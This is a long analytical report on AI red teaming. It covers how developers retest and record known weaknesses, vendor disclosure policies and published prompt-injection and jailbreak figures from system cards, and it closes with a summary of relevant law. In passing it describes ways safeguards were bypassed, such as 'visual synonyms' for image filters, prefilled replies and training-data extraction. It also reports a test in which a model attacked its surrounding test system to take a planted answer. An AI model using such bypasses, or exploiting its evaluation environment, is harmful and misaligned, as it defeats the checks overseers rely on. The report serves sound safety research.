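The finding closest to this question comes from the expert in risk management, who said a manager told the testers to use their imaginations, because if an attack worked and was documented online, "the engineers would have fixed it already". According to Ren and colleagues, such advice can arise when defenders see a list of known attacks and strengthen the system against them in advance. Those attacks then achieve less, so organisations encourage testers to invent new ones instead of thoroughly testing those they know.

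For the manager to be right, the engineers must have heard of the attack and decided to fix it, and the fix must stop variants of the attack and still work in the current version. Any of these conditions can fail. As earlier examples showed, many repairs cover only the reported prompts, and engineers can undo a good repair by accident. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, cite experiments in which training on fewer than 100 examples broke a model's safety training, and further training on harmless examples also weakened it. A team that retrains a chatbot for an unrelated purpose could therefore bring back an old weakness without knowing it.

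Suppose that the engineers have fixed 80% of the documented attacks, and that each fix has a 90% chance of surviving each new version. After four versions, the share that is still fixed is

0.80 × 0.90⁴ ≈ 52%.

The manager's assumption was mostly right at first, but it is now wrong for nearly half of the attacks. Nobody inside the company will notice, because the testers don't try these attacks. The next manager may even take the absence of reports about them as proof that the fixes worked.

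The manager had a reason to discourage known attacks, since testers' time is scarce. The judges of the OLMo contest at DEF CON also rejected reports that only added another example of a known failure mode. If a developer tried each of 300 documented attacks 200 times on every new version, that would be 60,000 tries per version, or 1,000 hours of work by hand at a minute per try.

Even repeated testing cannot cover every possible input. Spelda and Stritecky borrow an argument from software testing, where the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially with its branches. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a million paths, and a language model accepts far more varied input. They conclude that a developer can repeat the cycle of safety training and red teaming several times and still have no dependable guarantee.

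A developer could also retest a random 30 of the 300 attacks on each new version, rather than retesting all of them or assuming that the fixes still work. This would cut the work to 6,000 tries. If 30 of the 300 attacks have started to work again, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only three have, the chance is 27%. A small sample would therefore quickly show a manager that many fixes have failed, but it could easily miss a single old weakness that has returned. The developer would still need to retest the most dangerous attacks every time.

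Software could do much of this, since rerunning a stored prompt takes no imagination. In the interviews, 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on existing ones, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Large developers now have much more capable tools, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. Long conversations remain hard to replay, and somebody has to check the grader, but this takes little effort compared with 1,000 hours of manual work for each version.

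Security red teams work in the opposite order to the one the manager recommended. According to Sinha and colleagues, they use tools to deal with the easy, known faults before turning to complex ones, because attackers work that way. This seems the better policy, since an attacker can read the same online documentation as the testers and has no reason to skip an attack because it is old.

### Muted responses to published weaknesses

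Outside researchers can repeat an attack without a manager's permission, but in the early years of chatbots they often got little visible response either. The 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues covered 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaks, as well as six exercises run mostly by companies. Some researchers had reported weaknesses to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the weaknesses mostly persisted. Feffer and colleagues described the developers' public responses as muted and mixed.

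They found one rare exception. After researchers discovered how to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and changed its terms of use to forbid it. OpenAI made both changes only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after they first notified the company. Publication may have forced OpenAI to act, or the company may have been working on the problem throughout those 90 days. The ban could also discourage honest researchers from checking whether the fix still works, and it would do little to stop criminals.

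All six exercises found problems, but none led a developer to withhold a model. To explain this, Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicts of interest may keep a company's own testers from ever recommending that a release be blocked, and that outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to make it happen. However, the review relied on companies' disclosures, from which it was often impossible to tell whether a developer had dealt with a risk.

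Much of this no longer applies. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after internal tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic, testers repeatedly attacked repaired safeguards, which is evidence that at least some developers now respond to repeated findings.

Reporting has also become easier. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) traced how AI vendors changed their policies for receiving vulnerability reports. Three vendors made changes related to AI in 2021 and 2022 combined, seven in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 by August. Among policies that mention AI, 65% give a timeline for responding to reports, compared with 31% of policies that don't mention it.

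Some of the changes narrowed what vendors would accept. Of the AI-related changes, 38% concerned what was in scope and 19% what was out of scope. Only three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks counted them as eligible. These figures describe what vendors say they will accept. A vendor can acknowledge a report within the promised three days and never add a test.

### Duties on both sides

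One proposal for making findings harder to ignore comes from computer security. Sinha and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI red teams and the organisations they test should hold each other accountable, as their counterparts in security already do. Before an exercise, the two sides agree on rules of engagement, which state what the testers may attack, what kind of attacker they should imitate and what they must report. Afterwards, the red team has to demonstrate each weakness and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the organisation has to work with the team on repairs.

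AI red teams seem to have mostly skipped the first step. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported a stage of preparation before the testing, although research papers may say little about such arrangements even where they exist. The paper's proposed division of duties is roughly as follows:

| Matter | Host organisation | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Define the scope, the likely attackers and the material needed for repairs | Advise from experience, then follow the agreed rules and the host's priorities |
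| Legal protection | Protect testers who act in good faith | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed limits |
| Publication | Set a disclosure policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report weaknesses according to that policy |
| Informing others affected | Settle who is responsible and keep the red team up to date | Inform them if responsible, or else consider asking about progress |

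Sinha and colleagues support the last of these duties with an example that followed the ChatGPT case. After OpenAI had patched the weakness that revealed training data, Google released models with the same weakness. The researchers say better coordination might have prevented this. An outsider would see another repeated finding, but neither company had necessarily ignored a report about its own product.

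Written rules might have helped the team that tested the weather system. If its client had agreed in advance that attacks on the sensors were in scope, the testers could have cited that agreement when managers told them to stop. Such rules would have been less help to the six juniors who faced seventeen senior engineers, because the host writes much of the agreement and usually pays for the work. Legal protection is the duty that vendors have most visibly begun to accept. Piao and colleagues found some form of it in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that don't.

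The proposal doesn't require either side to run an attack again on the next version, or the host to tell the testers whether it has changed its own tests. A host could therefore perform every duty in the table, repair each reported weakness and still keep the same tests for years. Another clause in the rules of engagement could close this gap by stating which earlier findings the team will retest and who will see the results.

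Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge critics who think that AI differs too much from ordinary software for this model, and that borrowing its structure now would hold back a fast-changing field. They reply that attackers don't care whether a weak point lies in the AI or in the software around it. That is a good argument for testing the two together, but it doesn't show that formal duties change how developers test. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't compare organisations with and without such duties.

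### Good reasons for not adding a test

A developer may know that a weakness keeps returning and still be right to leave its tests alone. Majumdar and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of how companies red-team, write that organisations don't need to address every risk that testers identify. An outsider can't tell a considered decision from neglect, because no new test appears in either case.

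The simplest reason is a lack of money. A red teamer told Ren and colleagues that leading companies could afford to put staff and computing power into security, while those trying to catch up concentrated on avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. Every test a developer adds also takes resources from another. A developer that leaves out a test for this reason should be able to show that it ranked the untested weakness below the risks it does test for. A small company that ranks a harmless quirk near the bottom and never tests for it has made a sensible choice. But a tight budget doesn't explain the decision if the weakness ranked near the top and the money went to something less serious.

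Other weaknesses may be easier to contain than to remove. For over ten years, researchers have studied images that fool image classifiers, but they have made little progress in preventing them. Sinha and colleagues compare such faults to Spectre, a class of weakness in modern processors that engineers can't fully patch. In such cases, engineers block known attacks where they can, make new ones harder and add further layers of protection. A developer that handles a weakness this way gains little from showing every month that the model still fails without those protections. But because it now depends on them, there should be tests showing how often new variants of the attacks get through the complete product. Without such tests, the developer is only assuming that the protections work.

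The developer may also accept the risk. When Piao and colleagues looked at why vendors refuse certain AI reports, they found these reasons:

- Eight vendors said the reports showed no sufficient impact.
- Seven said the model was behaving as expected.
- Five pointed to results that nobody could reproduce reliably.
- Four considered the risk low.
- Two said that they couldn't patch the problem.

GitHub, for example, described accepting a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may not be feasible. Google runs a separate channel for reports of abuse, so such exclusions don't prove that a company ignores the problem.

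Difficulty reproducing a result is the weakest of the five reasons, because an attacker can keep trying. Calling the behaviour expected also needs support, because a developer can say that about almost anything after the fact. It is more convincing if the developer recorded its decision to accept the behaviour before the weakness came back, named someone responsible for that decision and said what would make it reconsider. For example, a chatbot that gives in to false claims may be a tolerable risk in a quiz game, but that reason no longer applies if the developer then sells the same model to pharmacies without reviewing the decision.

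Finally, a company may have changed its tests without disclosing it. Feffer and colleagues found that companies often withheld details of their repairs when the model was publicly available, and they link the general reluctance to publish results to the fear of giving attackers ideas. That fear is a reasonable basis for withholding a working attack or the exact rules of a filter, but a poor reason to withhold the fact that a test exists, when it began or how many earlier findings it covers. The company could let an outside assessor see the confidential part, or publish it after a grace period.

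Any of these reasons is easier to believe if the developer acted on it in a way that cost money or limited its choices, such as testing a higher-ranked risk or restricting where it sells the model. The manager in the interviews also gave a reason, which he could easily have checked by asking the engineers which of the documented attacks they had fixed, when they had last tried them and on which version.

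## How the process is recorded and judged

Engineers need a record to know when they last tried an old attack. Developers publish test results, mostly in system cards, but they write a separate card for each model, so the history of a weakness that lasts through five models is spread over five documents.

### What a record has to hold

To follow one weakness over time, an outsider needs a record organised by failure mode, with an identifier that stays the same when the model changes. The record must include the versions of the model and its safeguards, since a new filter can hide a fault that is still in the model. It must also include the testers' instructions and access, because both affect what they find, as well as the attempts and successes, the fix, the retest and any change to later tests.

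Here is an invented record for the chatbot that gives in to false claims:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | FM-014: gives up a correct answer when the user claims expertise or insists |
| Reports | March 3 (geography), March 19 (physics), April 2 (multiplication), from three testers |
| Versions | Model 4.1, system prompt 12, no filter for this fault |
| Instructions and access | "Get the model to endorse a false statement"; chat window only, up to ten turns |
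| Before the fix | Failed on 40 of 200 tries with reported prompts and 40 of 200 fresh variants |
| Suspected cause | Training that rewarded agreement |
| Fix | Model 4.2 (April 20), trained to keep correct answers under pressure in many subjects |
| Retest | Failed on 2 of 200 tries with reported prompts and 24 of 200 fresh variants; same grader and settings |
| Side effects | Contradicted users who were right in 5% of cases, up from 3% |
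| Decision | Head of product accepted the remaining risk until model 4.3 |
| Later tests | 200 new variants before every release; more than 20 failures stop the release |
| Next result | Model 4.3 failed on 18 of 200 new variants and went out |

A record that ended at the retest would show a repair but not whether the developer now tests differently. The entry for model 4.3 shows the developer using the new test, with a limit that could have stopped the release. It doesn't show further progress, because the fall from 24 failures to 18 could easily be due to chance.

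The record contains no attack prompts, so the developer could publish it without giving attackers much help.

### What developers publish

Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI commonly asks outside red teamers to write down the prompts and replies, the type of harm, a risk level, and how they chose that level. The testers can't fill in the rest of the record, because the developer decides on the fix and the later tests.

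The same paper mentions sexual images from two generations of OpenAI's image generator without connecting them. Red teamers got past the original defences with "visual synonyms", descriptions of something that merely looks like the forbidden subject, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Testers of DALL-E 3 later found jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit images. A reader can't tell whether these jailbreaks used visual synonyms or an unrelated weakness, and the paper gives no success rates for either generation.

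OpenAI's later system cards make it possible to follow prompt injection across several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores on two tests of known attacks, one for connectors (links to outside services such as email) and one for search and function-calling (in which a model uses software tools). Higher scores are better:

| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
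| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dropped both tests, saying that recent models had saturated them. That is clearly true of the connectors test. On the other test, Sol's last published score still left room for improvement, and OpenAI didn't publish Astra's score, so readers can't check whether the test was saturated.

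The replacement test uses attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI added the test's results to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against Sol. The Astra card reports that Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%. Sol's two figures add up to 100%, so a reader can follow this test from one card to the next.

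On this test, Astra's failure rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's. But OpenAI had trained Astra with the same kind of attacker, which may have helped it more against GPT-Red than against others. The security firm Gray Swan ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks written for its public contests. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra, about a third as often. OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards were on in this test but doesn't say whether Sol's were.

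Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 more clearly separates the model's own resistance to attack from the effect of its safeguards. In one test, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios in which Claude used a browser. Without safeguards and with extended thinking on, they succeeded at least once in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, they succeeded in one scenario against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. So the safeguards were already stopping nearly all of these attacks before the model improved.

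The prompt-injection section doesn't explain what Anthropic changed to bring about the improvement. An explanation would be useful because, in the same test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, two other recent models. If one training method accounts for the difference, an outsider can't identify it from the card.

The Opus 5 card says that the attacker in its coding test refined its methods on earlier models and then used them on Opus 5. Its attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% of the time against Opus 5. The low rate shows that Opus 5 resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but an attacker that practised on Opus 5 might do better.

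Anthropic also retired a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, which its models had nearly mastered, and replaced it with one from Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. On the new benchmark, an attacker given 15 attempts had a 5.5% chance of success against Opus 4.8 and a 2.0% chance against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 33.6% success rate within ten attempts against Opus 4.5, but on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, so the three figures can't be read as a trend.

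Even two results from the new benchmark may not be comparable. Anthropic reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, while OpenAI reports 27.0%. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's larger set also included attacks from April. Both figures may be right, but they would look contradictory in a record that gave only the benchmark's name.

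The model's name isn't enough either. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and Anthropic says that routine changes to its evaluations have altered its older models' scores. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes a web page where OpenAI planned to keep publishing results after launch. The page could help readers follow changes if each result included its date and the exact versions of the model and evaluation.

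Here is how the published accounts compare with the invented record:

| Field | Ahmad and colleagues: sexual images | OpenAI's cards: prompt injection | Anthropic's Opus 5 card: prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier for the failure mode | Missing | Missing; only the tests have names | Missing; only the tests have names |
| Versions | Product generation | Model names; safeguards partly stated | Model names, with and without safeguards |
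| Instructions and access | General practice only | Type of attacker | Type of attacker, its preparation and its attempts |
| Attempts and successes | Missing | Mostly rates | Rates, scenarios and attempts per scenario |
| Fix | "Reinforced" defences | Training against an automated attacker | Safeguards described; change to the model missing |
| Retest | Missing | Next model, partly on new tests | Next model, on the same scenarios |
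| Later tests | Automated evaluations in some areas | Two tests dropped, one added | One benchmark replaced; bug bounty results pending |

Testers' instructions are often missing from research papers as well. Feffer and colleagues found that some papers print them in full, others withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red teaming without describing them. They call results published without the instructions "uninterpretable". That word seems too strong for a single demonstrated failure, but it is fair for success rates.

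Anthropic sometimes notes that a weakness has recurred but doesn't give its history. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says that the model occasionally gave too much practical detail about drugs or disordered eating, as past releases had, and that the system prompt partly reduced the problem. The overall score for harmful requests doesn't show how often this fault occurred. In its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported worse responses to some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of the problem through the system prompt and promised to work on it in training for later models. A record organised by failure mode would list that promise as unresolved until a later result showed that the problem had been fixed.

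OpenAI came closer to a complete record after the Hugging Face breach. For the Astra card, it took some of the hardest tasks from a public hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test system, where a model could get it by attacking that system instead of its assigned target. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol did so in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI says it built the test after the breach and didn't create training exercises to match it. It also warns that the test covers only two planted services, so Astra's result doesn't show that it would respect every boundary. OpenAI reports the failure, the new test and both models' results, but not what score would have led it to hold back Astra's release.

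Outside databases could supply the missing identifiers. AVID (2026), a public collection of reports on AI vulnerabilities, assigns the number AVID-2026-R0359 to a prompt-injection test that an OpenAI model hosted by Together AI passed in 253 of 256 attempts. The entry names both companies, which helps because the host may add its own safeguards. But the number covers only one test of one model, so someone still has to link it to reports of the same failure mode elsewhere.

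### Measures of the process

With enough such records, an outsider could measure how well a developer handles its findings. The simplest measure is the average time from the first report to a passed retest. Developers can shorten it by choosing instance fixes, and it is misleading if it leaves out unfinished work. Suppose a developer repaired eight weaknesses in four days each and has left two open for 200 days. The average for finished repairs is four days, but including the open cases at their current age raises it to 43 days, and it will keep rising while they stay open.

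Another measure is the share of repaired weaknesses that return. The number that return should be divided by the number retested, because otherwise a developer that never retests would have a perfect score. If a developer repairs 40 weaknesses, retests ten of them on the next model and finds that three have returned, the share is 30%. Dividing by all 40 would give 7.5%. Even the 30% could be misleading if the developer retested only the weaknesses it was worried about.

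Published results rarely include enough detail to calculate how many repaired weaknesses came back. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported minor regressions from Sonnet 4.6 in resisting harmful system prompts and prefilled replies (in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer), but these changes in scores don't give that number. OpenAI says in the overview of the Astra card that it used regression tests for jailbreaks from earlier rounds, but doesn't say there how many it tried or how many still worked.

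The share of findings that become regression tests seems closer to measuring whether a developer has learned from its testers, but it too depends on the denominator. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for biological risks, experts sent in 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its risk threshold. For each of the 16, OpenAI either patched the problem or decided that the content was allowed. If five of them had become regression tests, the share would be 31% of the submissions above the threshold but only 3% of all submissions.

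OpenAI tested a new version of its monitor on a set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. The new version caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in the whole set. Under OpenAI's procedure for new jailbreaks, the repair team may also update the safety evaluations. But the share can be high even if none of the tests uses fresh variants, and counting only additions would miss tests that the developer later drops.

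A developer can also measure how much effort it takes to find the next failure. As in a retest, the testers, their access and the definition of a failure have to stay roughly the same. *GPT-Red* succeeded in far more scenarios than human testers did, so a developer that switched from people to this attacker might find failures faster even if the model were no weaker.

The Opus 5 card gives unusually specific figures for outside tests of its cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks, using prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely on other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours without completing any, which doesn't show that the safeguards were hard to beat. If successes came at a constant average rate, then by the rule of three, 16 hours without one would still be compatible with a success about every five hours.

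In earlier testing of ChatGPT Agent, FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, or about one every 13 hours. This doesn't show that the Opus 5 safeguards were several times harder to beat, because the teams tested for different harms and FAR.AI's three findings got past only some of the defences. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. The card's introduction doesn't give the number found, so we can't tell from the GPU hours how hard the next jailbreak was to find.

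### How likely the next finding is to be new

If testers keep reporting the same weaknesses, a developer may wonder whether they have found nearly all there is to find. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives a rough answer:

chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of findings.

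Suppose a developer has 60 findings, and six kinds of failure have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next finding will be a new kind of failure is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. If one of the 60 findings were picked at random, there would be a 10% chance that none of the other 59 was of the same kind, because that is true only of the six that appeared once. The next finding should have about the same chance of being new if testers keep working in the same way.

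The estimate is rough because there are so few findings. By chance, the testers might have seen four or eight kinds only once, which would have given an estimate of 7% or 13%.

Testers who share their methods can make the estimate much too low. When one tester discovers a kind of failure and tells the others, they report it too, so it no longer counts as seen once, and the total number of findings goes up. Suppose that 12 kinds each appear twice in the log of 60 findings only because a colleague copied the first tester's method. Removing the 12 copies leaves 48 findings and 18 kinds seen once, which raises the estimate from 10% to 37.5%. The developer would have thought that testing was nearly complete when more than a third of new, independent findings might be of unfamiliar kinds.

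Automated attackers that settle on one trick have the same effect. Rejecting duplicates, as the judges at DEF CON did, raises the estimate instead. If a developer deletes all repeats before counting, each kind of finding will appear only once and the estimate will be 100%, however well the testers know the model. The developer therefore has to log repeated findings, including those it doesn't pay for, and mark which testers worked independently.

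The answer also depends on whether the developer groups failures by technique or by suspected cause. A 10% chance of finding a new kind of failure doesn't indicate how severe that failure would be, or what a different team with new methods might find.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty to test models adversarially. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce it began a year later.

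The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with EU law. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to report their evaluations and safety measures to the EU's AI Office, and to make those measures robust against attacks such as jailbreaks. When they update a model's report, they must explain what changed and why. This could reveal that a finding led to a new test, but the code doesn't require developers to record what each finding led to. The full reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

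California's SB 53, signed on September 29, 2025 and in force since January 1, 2026, requires transparency but doesn't prescribe red teaming. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law covers risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a chatbot's habit of accepting false claims would normally fall outside it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a jailbreak that testers find before it harms anyone would not usually qualify. The law doesn't require developers to say whether they changed their tests because of a finding.

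Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it uses one compliance framework for both the California law and the EU code. A single internal record of each weakness could also serve both, although neither requires the developer to publish such a record.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. This would have helped outsiders check a result, but developers would not have had to say whether an earlier finding had led to the test. The later amendments brought the law closer to California's, which emphasizes published frameworks and incident reports.
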